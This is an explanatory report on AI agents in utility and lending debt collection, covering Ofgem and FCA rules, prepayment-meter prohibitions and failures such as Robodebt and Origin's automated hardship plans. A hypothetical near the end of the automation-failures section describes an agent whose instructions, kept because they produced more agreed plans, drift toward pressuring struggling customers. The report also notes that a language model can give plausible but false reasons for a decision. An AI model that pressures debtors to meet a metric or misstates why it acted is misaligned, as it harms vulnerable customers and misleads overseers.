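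Disconnection for debt is now very rare, because suppliers normally turn to prepayment first. A prepayment meter supplies energy only while it has credit, apart from a small emergency allowance, so a customer with no money loses supply without anyone at the company deciding to disconnect them. To address this, Condition 27A requires suppliers to look for prepayment customers who are running out of credit or rationing their energy, and to offer support, including extra credit for vulnerable customers where appropriate. A customer who tells an AI agent "I'm only putting the heating on when the kids are home" has given it a reason to act, even without asking for help.

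### Prepayment meters without consent

Even before Ofgem decided to tighten the rules, suppliers had to check that a prepayment meter was safe and reasonably practicable before installing it. Ofgem acknowledged in that decision, *Involuntary PPM* (2023), that some had not done so properly. In one of the resulting cases, British Gas agreed in May 2026 to pay £20 million into a redress fund, according to Credit Connect's *British Gas to pay customer settlement after force-fitting of prepayment meters* (2026).

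Since November 2023, a supplier has had to try to contact the customer at least ten times and make a welfare visit to the home before installing a prepayment meter without consent. The rules also apply when a supplier remotely switches a smart meter to prepayment. An AI agent could send that command using only the account data, with no installer at the home who might notice a cot or an oxygen cylinder. The agent cannot complete the process alone, however, because a person has to make the welfare visit.

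Ofgem's *PPM Guidance (Safe and Reasonably Practicable)* (2023) sorts households into groups. Unlike much regulatory guidance, it is binding, through condition 28. The "Do not install" groups include:

- households that need a continuous supply for health reasons, including dependence on powered medical equipment;
- households where everyone is aged 75 or over and there is no other support in the home;
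- households with a child under two;
- households where someone has a severe illness or a medical need for a warm home;
- households where nobody is physically or mentally able to top up the meter.

A recent bereavement comes under "Further assessment needed", so the woman's supplier could still install a meter without her consent, but only after considering whether she could use it safely and afford to keep it in credit. A supplier that goes ahead must give the customer some initial credit on the new meter. Ofgem (2023) wrote this requirement into both the gas and electricity licences.

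Suppliers also face limits on warrants, the court orders that let them enter a home. A supplier must not use a warrant if the experience would be severely traumatic for the customer because of their mental capacity or psychological state. This ban has no exceptions, but deciding whether it applies takes more judgment than applying most other rules in the licence. The supplier can also charge only a limited amount for the warrant. These protections run to 2027 under Ofgem's *Extending protections on prepayment meters installed under warrant to 2027*.

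### Why software can enforce a prohibition but not a judgment

A supplier can turn the five "Do not install" groups into five questions on the account, each answered yes, no or unknown. Before the switching tool sends a command, the program checks the answers and blocks the command unless all five are "no". An engineer can test all 243 combinations of answers in an afternoon, and the language model cannot override the result, even if a customer persuades it to try. Because someone in the household may fall ill or have a baby, the program can also treat an answer more than a month old as unknown.

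The most important part of this design is that the tool refuses when the answer is "unknown" as well as when it is "yes". If it refused only on a "yes", a supplier that had never asked about medical equipment would pass every check.

The guarantee covers only the last step, because a person or an agent must first fill in the answers. If the agent records "no medical equipment" after a customer has mentioned a "breathing machine", the program will act on the mistake. The group for people aged 75 or over also requires a small judgment about what counts as support in the home. The welfare visit gives a second chance to catch such errors before the meter changes.

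The prohibition also leaves a gap around consent, because it concerns only prepayment without consent. An agent might ask a tired customer whether moving to prepayment would help and receive the answer "fine, whatever". The tool would then treat this as a voluntary request. Prepayment must still be safe and reasonably practicable for a customer who asks for it, so a supplier could run the same five checks on every request and send the exceptions to staff. This would cause a delay of a day or two for a few people who want a prepayment meter and could manage it well, but they would keep their supply while they waited.

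Assessing a customer's ability to pay takes judgement that fixed rules cannot fully replace. A programmer can make the payment plan tool refuse to run until the agent has entered the customer's income and essential spending. This prevents the most serious omission, but a completed form does not prove that the supplier took all reasonable steps. For example, a customer might enter £40 a month for food for two people, which could be a typing error or a sign that they are skipping meals. The agent should ask which it is, but no rule written in advance will cover every answer that ought to prompt a question.

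The supplier could replace the judgment with a formula, such as 5% of income, and enforce it in code. This would make the agent consistent, but it would set payments too high for some households and too low for others, and the supplier would no longer be treating them case by case. Some coded limits are still useful, such as a block on any instalment larger than the money a household has left over each month. Within those limits, the result depends on the model or a member of staff, and the supplier can estimate how often it is wrong but cannot rule out errors.

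### A household with a baby and an oxygen machine

Suppose a couple in England have an eight-month-old daughter, and the father relies on an oxygen concentrator that runs on mains electricity. They owe £600 for electricity after missing four payments. One evening in November, he tells the supplier's agent that they can't pay this month either, because the oxygen machine uses a lot of electricity and they have a little one.

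The supplier must find out what the couple can afford, because it already has reason to believe that they are struggling to pay. It also needs the child's age, because "a little one" might be eight months old or four years old, and it should ask what would happen to the father if the power failed. An oxygen concentrator drawing 350 watts day and night uses 252 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, which costs about £68 at 27p per kilowatt-hour. The company that provides home oxygen for the NHS refunds the cost of this electricity. The agent should ask whether the couple have been receiving the refund, as a good collector would. If they haven't, they may be owed about £270 for the four months, nearly half the debt.

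The supplier must offer the couple instalments based on their ability to pay. If they have £20 a month left after essential spending and their current energy use, the instalment should be no more than £20, even though the debt will then take two and a half years to clear. The supplier should also offer deductions from benefits if they qualify, and places on the Priority Services Register so that the network company can plan for the father's needs in a power cut. It must also give advice on saving energy, but the standard advice to switch off appliances overnight would be dangerous in this home.

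The standard list of payment options includes prepayment where it is safe and reasonably practicable. Prepayment is very unlikely to be safe here, so an agent that recited the whole list would suggest an option that could stop the father's oxygen. The supplier can use ordinary software to remove prepayment from the list before it reaches the model.

The supplier must not install a prepayment meter, or switch a smart meter to prepayment, without the couple's consent. Either the concentrator or the baby is enough to prohibit this. The daughter's age will stop being a reason when she turns two, but the concentrator will still be one, so the program must not lift the block then.

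The absolute winter ban on disconnection protects certain pensioner households, and this household is not one of them. However, the supplier must take all reasonable steps to avoid disconnecting a household with a chronically sick member between October and March. It is also hard to see how cutting off a man who needs oxygen could be fair treatment under condition 0. Many suppliers have also signed a voluntary commitment never to knowingly disconnect customers who could not keep themselves safe without supply. A supplier would do best to give its agent no means of disconnecting anyone, and it would lose very little by doing so.

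### Ofgem's guidance on AI

Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026) sets out good practice for suppliers, network companies, AI developers and others. Ofgem published it on 13 May 2026, a year after the first edition. The guidance neither adds nor removes licence conditions, and the licence prevails if the two conflict. Ofgem considers the existing rules appropriate for AI, though it may change its approach as the technology develops. It says the use of AI "does not excuse or mitigate" a breach. Penalties can reach 10% of a company's turnover.

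The part on consumer interactions is mainly about software that helps staff. In Ofgem's example, AI summarises a customer's case history and highlights the main issues and relevant policies for the staff member. Ofgem warns that a poor system could supply inaccurate or irrelevant information and lead to unfair treatment. It suggests a risk assessment, monitoring, access to redress and training for staff to spot unfairness. In this passage, "agents" means people. The glossary defines AI agents, and Ofgem says their growing use is one reason for the new edition. But the example is little help to a supplier whose software talks to the customer and sets up the plan itself, because that supplier needs to know when the software must stop and hand over to a person.

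Ofgem is more specific about vulnerable consumers. It suggests that AI could help find people who should be on the Priority Services Register or who need attention during engineering works. It also warns that digitally excluded people are poorly represented in the data used to train AI. If a supplier trains a detector on past chat conversations, the detector will learn most about vulnerable people who use chat, and the register will gradually fill with customers like them. The supplier may see registrations rise and conclude that the system is working, even if it misses those who don't use chat. Ofgem recommends trials with robust evaluation, and other ways of reaching excluded customers, including work with other organisations. It does not suggest what share of vulnerable customers a system should find.

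Most of the new material concerns transparency and explainability, which Ofgem explored in workshops in January and February 2026. Ofgem wants companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or an automated decision, explain in plain language what led to a decision, and let those affected challenge it. Companies should also keep records of the basis for AI decisions and have a way to escalate any that look wrong, biased or opaque.

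For the woman with the £480 debt, this would mean knowing from the start that she is talking to software, and being able to find out why it asked for £40 a month. The supplier should base that explanation on a record of the income and spending figures entered, the plan requested and the limit that caused the tool to refuse it. It should not ask the model afterwards, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the result. Ofgem qualifies nearly all of this with the word "proportionate", so each supplier has to decide how much is enough, but conversations about arrears should be held to one of the highest standards.

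Ofgem argues against detailed rules for AI because they would have to cover every eventuality, which is very difficult when the technology changes quickly. This is a fair argument against rules on how to build a system, but a weaker one against rules on what a system may do to a customer. The prepayment prohibitions, for example, apply to any technology without mentioning AI, and a supplier can write most of them directly into code.

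### What the 2026 review of Ofgem changes

In April 2026 the government published the results of the first comprehensive review of Ofgem in its 25-year history. *The Ofgem Review* (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026) found that the regulator's structure, tools and capabilities were no longer sufficient for a more complex energy market. Consumer groups had complained to the review about weak enforcement and limited redress.

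The reforms would let Ofgem enforce consumer law without going through the courts. Ofgem can already penalise a supplier for breaching its licence, but consumer law also covers misleading statements by businesses in general. If an agent misstated the lowest instalment the supplier could accept, Ofgem might be able to act under either set of rules. The government also wants Ofgem to have the power to hold executives personally accountable for wrongdoing and to limit bonuses when a company breaks the rules. It plans to regulate parts of the sector that lack proper protection, such as heating oil, and to make compensation quicker and easier to get.

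These measures change what happens after a breach but largely keep the existing duties to vulnerable customers. The new powers are not yet in force because the government and Ofgem still have to implement the reforms.

Ofgem may change the duties themselves through separate work. Ofgem (2026) says it currently combines prescriptive rules with principles and is moving towards regulation based on outcomes. In June it asked for views on how to do this, and its *Consumer Outcomes* (2026) covers possible changes to the rules, market monitoring and compliance work. When the government asked whether energy should have a Consumer Duty like the FCA's, consumer groups were strongly in favour, while many companies feared duplication and too much regulation.

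The debt charity StepChange supports an outcomes-based framework but argues that outcomes should complement detailed rules, not replace them. It points out that suppliers can work around ambiguous rules, especially when monitoring and enforcement are limited, and that plans to strengthen the rules on debt have stalled. Automation strengthens this argument, because suppliers can enforce the list of "Do not install" households in code. If Ofgem replaced the list with a requirement that customers have a suitable way to pay, compliance would depend on judgment. That requirement would still be useful alongside the list, because it would cover households the list leaves out.

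### Water companies

The strongest protection for water customers in England and Wales is a legal ban, in force since 1999, on disconnecting a home because of an unpaid bill or restricting its flow to force payment. The ban applies all year and to every household, so no one has to establish who lives there. A water company can comply by giving its AI agent no tools that affect the supply. The company can still use debt collectors or go to court to recover the debt.

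Other duties depend on judgment, such as the customer-focused condition that the regulator Ofwat has included in water companies' licences since February 2024. It requires companies to understand their customers' needs, including those of people in vulnerable circumstances, and to support anyone who is struggling to pay or in debt. Ofwat's *Paying fair* guidelines cover bills and arrears, and its *Service for all* guidance covers customers who need extra help, including through priority services registers.

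Water companies must also offer WaterSure, a scheme that caps the bills of some customers with water meters. The household must receive a qualifying benefit and have either three or more children under 19 at home or someone with a medical condition that requires a lot of extra water. These criteria are specific enough for software to check. But few customers know about the scheme, so the agent has to recognise when to mention it, such as when a customer brings up home dialysis or a severe skin condition.

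In July 2025, after an independent commission led by Jon Cunliffe, the government announced that it would abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, and put the regulation of water companies under a single body. It also promised an ombudsman with legal powers to settle customers' disputes. Ofwat continues to enforce the existing licences until the new regulator takes over. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate arrangements, and their water companies are publicly owned.

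### How these duties compare with finance

Lenders and energy suppliers have similar duties when they talk to a customer in arrears. Both must notice signs of vulnerability, find out what the customer can afford and avoid pressing for more. An agent that missed the woman's remark about her husband would fail her in much the same way in either sector.

A lender can stop lending, but the couple with the oxygen machine will go on using electricity, so their payment plan has to cover new bills as well as the old debt. A supplier's mistake can also cause physical harm within hours. These differences help explain why energy and water have absolute prohibitions tied to particular households or to the supply itself, while the FCA relies more on general standards such as forbearance and due consideration.

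Finance has a more developed system for checking results than energy, because the Consumer Duty already requires outcome testing while Ofgem is still working out its equivalent. But the regulator has written energy suppliers a short list of actions that their agents must never take. A lender that wants such a list has to write most of it itself.

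## What went wrong when debt collection and billing were automated?

Governments and companies automated debt collection and billing long before software could hold a conversation, and courts and regulators have examined several of the failures in detail. The programs were simple; one spread people's income evenly over the year, and another raised a customer's instalments if she did not answer a text message. Firms usually connect AI agents to programs like these, so the old faults can remain even when the conversation is much better.

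### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it thought it had overpaid. It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a judgment approving compensation for those affected. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of those people.

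Benefit payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme's software spread income figures from the tax office evenly over the period under review and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time.

Suppose a man earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. He claims benefit only while he is out of work, and correctly reports that he has no income. The software divides his yearly pay of A$26,000 by 26, so it shows A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight in which he claimed. Under a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200, he appears to have been overpaid A$400 a fortnight, or A$5,200 in total, although he owes nothing. The average also understates his income while he was working, but he received no benefit then,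 so the errors do not cancel out.

Averaging works for anyone who earns the same amount every fortnight, so the software would have passed a test on people with steady jobs. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), an earlier judgment in the same case, a Federal Court of Australia judge said it should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge that many people on benefits do not have steady jobs. An article in Austaxpolicy explains that averaging was a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

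A mismatch was still a fair reason to make enquiries. When officials recalculated some of the debts by other means, they found that the person owed at least as much as the government had collected. The government's worse mistake was to treat the mismatch as a debt unless the person could explain it. The scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), so someone who received a letter in 2017 might need payslips from a job they had left six years earlier. If they didn't provide enough information, the government held them liable for the full amount and could take it from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

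In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that the law required officials to look at actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not comply. The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The proposal was part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting averaging and a public warning in 2017 from the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford.

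The government eventually withdrew the debts, promised refunds and, in 2021, settled a class action for A$112 million. A royal commission then called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted by Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). The commission's documents led to new claims that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. The government settled these claims without a trial for up to A$548.5 million more, and the court approved the settlement in June 2026. It also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the value of the unlawful debts.

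### Origin Energy

Origin, an Australian energy retailer that runs a programme for customers in hardship, admitted in *Australian Energy Regulator v Origin Energy Electricity Ltd* (Federal Court of Australia, 2022) that its software had set up payment plans without taking the customer's capacity to pay into account. The law required Origin to consider this for each plan, much as British suppliers must consider ability to pay.

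When the software proposed a fairly small increase in a customer's instalments, it sent a text message asking the customer to call if the new amount was unaffordable. If the customer did not call within three days, the software cancelled the old plan and started a new one at the higher amount. It did this to 4,183 customers. For larger increases, Origin tried to phone the customer and then wrote to them. After ten days without a reply, the software cancelled the plan for "non-engagement", even if the customer was still making payments.

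Another rule cancelled a plan if, four business days after an instalment was due, the customer had paid less than 90% of it. A customer who paid A$89 of an A$100 instalment would lose the plan. If this was the first such cancellation in a year, the software immediately set up a new plan on the same terms, which the customer had just shown they could not meet.

Origin had a written hardship policy that the Australian Energy Regulator had approved, but the software did not follow it. Anyone who reviewed the policy would have found nothing wrong, and a firm that judges an AI agent by reading its instructions could miss the same kind of failure.

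The Australian Energy Regulator reported that Origin had admitted breaking its hardship obligations more than 100,000 times over nearly four years. More than 90,000 customers were affected, according to iTnews' *Origin Energy fined $17m over automated hardship system*. In June 2022 the court imposed penalties of A$17 million, then the largest total under the national energy retail laws. It also ordered Origin to have staff run checks before disconnecting anyone in payment difficulty, including whether the customer was keeping to a payment plan and had been offered one twice in the past year.

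The case began when staff at EWON, the energy and water ombudsman for New South Wales, noticed that almost half of all complaints about affordability and disconnection came from Origin's customers. EWON and its counterpart in South Australia raised 62 complaints with the regulator, roughly one for every 1,450 customers affected. They will have received others that they did not pass on, but the ratio suggests that few people in hardship complain about a payment plan, and that Origin could have learned little about its software from a low number of complaints.

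### AGL

At AGL, another Australian energy retailer, software kept accepting money from customers who had left. Customers on welfare could pay their bills through Centrepay, a government service that deducts an agreed sum from each benefit payment and sends it to the company. AGL was supposed to cancel the deduction when a customer left, but often did not. Every evening its software posted the incoming payments to the right accounts, including closed accounts with no debt.

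Between late 2016 and late 2021, AGL received A$468,310 in this way from 483 former customers, an average of about A$970 each. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Energy Regulator v AGL Retail Energy Limited (Relief Hearing)* (2024) describes one person who lost A$50 a fortnight for about two years. AGL argued that the conduct was not on a large scale because it affected only about 1% of its Centrepay customers. The judge replied that the conduct should be viewed from the perspective of each customer, who had gone without part of their benefit.

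AGL's system correctly recorded that the account was inactive, the balance was zero and money was still arriving, but nobody had written a rule to stop the payments or alert staff. AGL repaid the first customer in September 2020 and the last in July 2022, without interest. Some customers had died by then. A sample letter seemed to blame the customers: "after you left us, you didn't update your Centrepay arrangement".

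Three appeal judges overturned the court's A$25 million penalty against AGL in August 2026. In *AGL Retail Energy Limited v Australian Energy Regulator*, Markovic, McEvoy and Younan (2026) held that a retailer "overcharges" a customer only if it has asserted a right to the money, for example by sending a bill. AGL had not done this but had only kept receiving payments, which it had to return under its contract with the government and under general law. AGL accepted that its system was inadequate, but the regulator must repay the penalty with interest. The regulator is now considering what the ruling means for similar proceedings it began against four Origin companies in December 2025.

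The overcharging rule covered a retailer's actions, but the software had caused the loss by leaving things as they were. A British regulator would have less trouble with such a case, because the FCA's rule on foreseeable harm covers omissions as well as actions. An AI agent that never tells a customer about a credit on her account could cause the same kind of loss.

### The British banks

The FCA has fined several British banks for their treatment of customers in arrears. In these cases, staff talked to the customers, but software and bank policy limited what staff could offer.

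Three Lloyds group companies paid £64 million for failings in how they handled mortgage arrears between 2011 and 2015. The banks used a system that set the minimum share of the monthly payment a call handler could accept without a senior colleague's permission. If the minimum was 60% and a customer normally paid £900, the handler could agree to £540 but would need permission for £500. Although this allowed exceptions, the FCA found that it created a risk that handlers would be inflexible. The banks had also lost many experienced staff in a cost-saving reorganisation, so nearly all the handlers were new to the job. About 526,000 customers were due to share some £300 million in redress.

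The tool that refused a £30-a-month plan to the woman with the £480 debt works in much the same way. An inexperienced handler or an AI agent is likely to treat the tool's figure as the answer and try to persuade the customer to accept it.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to TSB covers a wider range of faults. Some of the bank's incentive schemes could encourage staff to put the number of payment arrangements ahead of a proper discussion of what the customer could afford. In a limited number of cases, automated processes also charged two arrears fees in one period or failed to move an account to the next stage, so some customers heard nothing from the bank about forbearance. The FCA fined TSB £10.9 million, and the bank paid £99.9 million in redress to 232,849 customers who had lost money or been at risk of doing so between 2014 and 2020.

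TSB checked its treatment of customers one interaction at a time. A call in which a collector politely agrees a plan can pass such a check even if the customer's three earlier plans in the same year have failed. An independent reviewer appointed at the FCA's request followed 400 customers through the whole process and found unfair outcomes in 55% of cases. The reviewer chose people who had spent a long time in arrears, so the figure does not apply to all TSB's customers, but the bank's own checks were least informative for this group.

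Barclays, which the FCA fined £26 million, had the largest group of affected customers. According to Finextra's *FCA fines Barclays £26 million over treatment of customers in financial difficulty*, the bank paid more than £273 million in redress to at least 1.53 million accounts. In all three cases the redress was several times the fine, so a lender weighing the savings from an AI agent against the risk should count the cost of redress as well as the fine.

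### British Gas, where people did the work

Replacing software with people would not have prevented all of this harm. When British Gas fitted prepayment meters without customers' consent, people handled much of the process. They decided whether to seek a warrant, talked to the customers and went to their homes. (The company also switched some smart meters to prepayment remotely.)

Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026) relies on an audit of 383 cases drawn at random from 202,617 over five years. In 40 of them, or 10.4%, the customer was on a prepayment meter when it was not safe and reasonably practicable. That rate suggests about 21,000 such cases in total, plus or minus about 6,000. In 23 of the audited cases, British Gas went ahead with a warrant without properly assessing signs of risk on the account. Almost one in five accounts involved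 some breach of the duty to treat customers fairly.

Ofgem attributes these failures to weak procedures, training, records and quality checks, and some of the procedures worked much like software. British Gas could give extra credit to vulnerable customers who were running out of money for the meter. The rules required it to consider each case, but it set default limits on how much credit people could have and how often. Customer service staff enforced the limits and could refer cases upwards, but the guidance on when to do so was unclear. In 2023, the company replaced these referrals with a requirement for customers who already owed money for such credit to share their bank data. It normally refused further credit to those who would not.

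The checks for customers losing their supply were just as rigid. Smart meters gave British Gas detailed data on who was running out of credit, but it monitored these meters the same way as older ones. It excluded some customers who had recently been in touch and limited its interventions to four a year per customer, so someone who went without heating for a fifth time that year might have received no help.

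Citizens Advice, a network of advice charities, says its report on forced installations exposed the scandal three years before the settlement. British Gas stopped installing meters under warrant in February 2023, when Ofgem opened its investigation. In addition to paying £20 million into a redress fund, British Gas agreed to compensate customers and write off up to £70 million of vulnerable customers' energy debt. Ofgem says eight other suppliers paid a combined £73.6 million after a separate review. According to Ofgem's *OVO Energy*, the supplier settled a case about its monitoring of prepayment customers. It agreed to pay £7 million into the same fund and give customers at particular risk £3.4 million in credit or debt relief.

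### Which of the causes would an agent remove?

Robodebt started with wrong data, and an AI agent would do little about that problem. It reads the balance from the account record and has no independent way to tell that the figure is false. The man with the imaginary A$5,200 debt would get a clear and courteous explanation of how it arose, which he might find more convincing than a form letter. He would at least have a chance to say that he was out of work for half the year, but this helps only if the firm has given the agent a tool to put the debt on hold and someone then checks the calculation. Agents can also add errors, because a mistaken note from one conversation becomes part of the record for the next.

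An AI agent can help most where a program applied a rule without judgment, because it can talk to the customer. Origin's software could not ask why a customer had paid A$89 instead of A$100, but an agent can. Staff at Lloyds and British Gas could also ask, but they worked under fixed limits, and the process for getting around them was hard to use. An agent with the same limits will refuse the same requests, though probably in kinder words. A firm can check whether a limit is too tight by recording each request its tools reject and what the customer said beforehand. If the plan tool turns down hundreds of people a week who say they cannot afford more, the limit needs to change.

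Fixed rules can also protect customers. The ban on prepayment meters in certain homes is as rigid as any rule at Origin, but it stops the supplier from acting against the customer, while Origin's rules triggered action against customers by default. If the ban is applied to the wrong household, the supplier waits longer for its money, whereas a mistake under a rule like Origin's leaves the customer with a bill she can't pay.

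Robodebt and Origin also moved the burden of proof to the customer. An agent makes replying easier, since a customer could send a photograph of a payslip at midnight and ask what else the firm needed. But she would still have to prove that she did not owe the money, and the people least likely to reply to a text message, such as those in hospital or in the middle of a breakdown, are also unlikely to open a chat window. Automation also makes doubtful debts cheaper to pursue. A firm has a reason to drop weak enquiries when each one takes a member of staff an hour, but it loses that reason if an agent can contact 50,000 people in a day.

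The best protection is a rule, set outside the agent's control, that software must never treat a customer's silence as consent to pay more or as proof of a debt. Origin could still have sent its text messages but left the old instalments in place until the customer replied. It would have collected some money more slowly, and staff would have had to follow up more cases.

An AI agent is more likely to aggravate the lack of a route to a person than any of the other causes. Most of these customers could in theory reach somebody. Origin's messages asked people to call, Lloyds handlers could consult a senior colleague, and British Gas staff could refer a case upwards. But customers often couldn't reach a person who had both the authority to depart from the rule and a clear idea of when to use it. An agent adds another layer between the customer and that person. It could also shorten the wait by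 dealing with simple requests, leaving staff more time for the rest. But handing a customer over to staff doesn't help if they see the same limit on the screen and have no more power to change it.

Replacing human collectors with an AI agent ends their bonuses but not necessarily the targets that reward recovery, because the firm still chooses how to measure the agent. Suppose a lender tries two versions of an agent's instructions each month and keeps the one that produces more agreed plans. After a year, the instructions it has kept may put considerable pressure on customers, even though nobody at the lender decided to do so. Some human collectors ignore a bad target out of decency, but the agent applies its instructions in every conversation. The remedy is to choose between versions by outcome testing instead of the number of plans agreed.

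### Warnings that came years earlier

In every case where the record shows an early warning, the organisation or its officials received it years before taking effective action. The delay was as damaging as any fault in the software.

| Case | Early warning | When effective action came |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Late 2014: government lawyers doubt that averaging complies with the law | November 2019: the government stops relying on averaging alone |
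| Lloyds group | 2011: the banks identify some of the failings | After July 2015: the FCA finds too little progress and requires an independent review |
| AGL | June 2013: the welfare agency reports deductions from former customers | 2020: AGL starts refunds and automatic cancellation |
| TSB | December 2016: its former parent bank warns of poor treatment of borrowers | 2020: TSB acts after the FCA requires an independent review |
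| British Gas | 2018: an external review finds poor performance | After February 2023: Ofgem opens its investigation |

After the first warning, AGL introduced a manual report in August 2013 that listed closed accounts still receiving welfare money, and it told the government agency that it had made changes to ensure future compliance. The report stopped in January 2016, and AGL could not explain why. Staff noticed the large credit balances again in 2019, but one employee said in evidence that the problem "wasn't something that was prioritised". A senior executive said that the company ran an enormous number of processes and that its auditors concentrated on the areas of highest risk.

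An AI agent's written conversations could make such problems easier to find, for example by letting a firm search for customers who said they could not afford the plan they ended up with. But replacing staff also removes a source of warnings. A collector who hears the same complaint from ten people in a week may mention it to a manager. An agent will not do so unless somebody has built a way for it to report complaints, and the firm also needs someone to read those reports. TSB's assurance reviews found problems but attributed some of them to staff errors without examining the policies and training behind those errors. A firm could easily make the same mistake with an agent by correcting each bad reply and leaving the twelve-month limit in place.

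## Can an agent recognise vulnerability in a conversation?

Few customers describe themselves as vulnerable, so an agent has to notice signs of vulnerability in passing remarks, as a good debt collector does. Trained staff have cues and protocols for this, and developers can build some of them into an agent.

### How trained staff do it

A customer may tell a collector about a difficulty plainly ("I'm not very well at the moment") or only hint at it ("I don't understand you"). The Government Debt Management Function's *Debt Management Vulnerability Toolkit for frontline debt management staff* (2023), written for people who collect money owed to public bodies, calls these direct and indirect disclosures. The indirect one is harder to interpret because the cause might be a bad phone line, a confusing letter or a learning disability.

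Many of the toolkit's cues are facts the customer mentions in passing, such as a hospital appointment, a visit to a foodbank, a stay on a friend's sofa or a partner who controls the money. Others are behaviours, such as forgetting what was said earlier, asking unrelated questions or not knowing where the debt came from. The toolkit also suggests checking budgets closely. If the figures show money to spare but the customer still can't pay, the reason may be gambling or an illegal lender. An AI agent with the figures could do this check at least as reliably as a collector.

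The toolkit advises staff to follow up a hint by repeating what they heard, for example that the customer has not been able to put the heating on, and inviting the customer to say more. Some customers will say they are fine because they are worried about where the conversation is going. The collector should then offer some reassurance and, if the customer still doesn't want to talk, accept this and let them know they can talk about it later. A collector therefore does not have to be sure what a hint means, because a wrong guess only means having asked one unnecessary, polite question.

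Once a customer has disclosed something, British debt collectors often use a protocol called TEXAS:

- **T**hank the customer for telling you.
- **E**xplain how the organisation will use the information.
- Ask for e**X**plicit consent to record it.
- **A**sk how the situation affects the customer's ability to manage money and to communicate, and whether anyone helps them.
- **S**ignpost or refer the customer to help inside or outside the organisation.

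The consent step suits organisations that rely on consent as their legal basis for recording health information, and others may need different wording. An agent could follow all five steps easily enough, but it would first have to recognise the disclosure.

BRUCE is a protocol for spotting limits on a customer's ability to make decisions. Staff look at the customer's **B**ehaviour and talk, and at whether the customer can **R**emember information, **U**nderstand it, **C**ommunicate a decision and **E**valuate the options. They must presume the customer has capacity unless there is proof otherwise, and must not guess what is "wrong" with anyone. An agent following the protocol would therefore record that, after two explanations, a customer still could not say how much the instalment was, rather than record "possible dementia".

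Parts of BRUCE work well in a chat window. An agent can ask every customer to put the plan in their own words, a step busy collectors may skip. But text hides slurred speech and long silences, and a customer who can scroll up to reread an answer may show no sign of a poor memory.

### How many customers disclose

Most vulnerable customers have never told a financial firm about their circumstances. The FCA's *Vulnerability review* (2024) surveyed 1,500 UK adults, 1,000 of them vulnerable, in spring 2024. Of the vulnerable group, 42% had disclosed their needs or circumstances to a provider. According to the FCA's *Vulnerable customers encouraged to open up to firms* (2025), 19% did so because the firm encouraged them and 22% because they felt it was necessary. In the survey, 44% of vulnerable customers reported a negative experience with a financial firm, compared with 33% of other customers.

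Accounts of this research can be confusing because 58% appears in it twice with different meanings. Among vulnerable customers, 58% had not disclosed anything. Of those who had disclosed something, 58% said the firm made changes as a result. Asthana and Lovegrove's *Vulnerable customers* gives both figures within a few lines. Together, they imply that only about 24% of vulnerable customers had both disclosed something and seen a change as a result (58% of the 42% who had disclosed).

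Of the customers who disclosed a vulnerability, 74% said the provider asked the right questions and 57% felt that it cared. This does not prove that disclosure leads to better treatment, because people may be more willing to confide in a firm that already treats them well.

A quarter of vulnerable customers said they were uncomfortable explaining their situation to a provider. Of these, 37% were embarrassed, 24% did not want different treatment, 23% feared a worse deal and 19% did not know the firm could help. In follow-up interviews, a woman with a heart condition said it had "got nothing to do with" her financial providers, and a man with a gambling addiction kept quiet because he assumed his bank would stop him gambling. People with mental health conditions or anxiety were among the least likely to disclose their situation, so an agent that relies on customers to say they are vulnerable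 will miss many of those who most need care.

The FCA found that most firms had difficulty identifying vulnerable customers, particularly firms that deal with customers mainly online. In its 2023/24 survey of wealth managers, 49% of firms offering stockbroking to retail clients had identified no vulnerable customers. Since about half of UK adults have at least one characteristic of vulnerability, these firms had almost certainly overlooked some. Identification was still an area for improvement when the FCA surveyed 38 firms in October 2025, according to Panayi's *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review*.

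The FCA lists using AI to help identify vulnerability as good practice. According to Linklaters, the tool in the FCA's example checked call recordings for mentions of vulnerability. A tool like that can prompt a follow-up call, but an agent has to notice the mention during the conversation, before it sets up a payment plan.

### Five methods of detection

Firms can look for vulnerability with keyword rules, a trained classifier, a language model that reads the whole conversation, voice analysis or account data. Three messages show how the methods differ:

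- Explicit: "My husband died in April and I can't cope with the bills."
- Oblique: "It's only me here now, and he always did the bills."
- Misleading: "My phone died, and my husband will kill me if this is late."

| Method | Explicit message | Oblique message | Misleading message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Flag it because of "died" | Miss it, unless someone listed a similar phrase | Flag it wrongly because of "died" and "kill" |
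| Trained classifier | Flags it | Flags it if the training transcripts included similar remarks | Probably ignores it |
| Language model | Flags it | Probably flags it if its instructions say to look for such remarks | Probably ignores it |
| Voice analysis | Misses it if she speaks calmly | Misses it if she speaks calmly | Flags it if she sounds upset about being late |
| Account data | Show the missed payments but not the death | Show the missed payments, and perhaps the loss of a second income | Show nothing unusual if she has paid on time |

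A keyword program compares each message with a list of words and phrases. Developers can refine the list, for example by flagging "died" only when it appears within five words of a relative. That rule would still flag the misleading message, where "died" and "husband" are three words apart. The main advantage of keyword rules is that the same message always produces the same result, and anyone at the firm can read the rules to find out why.

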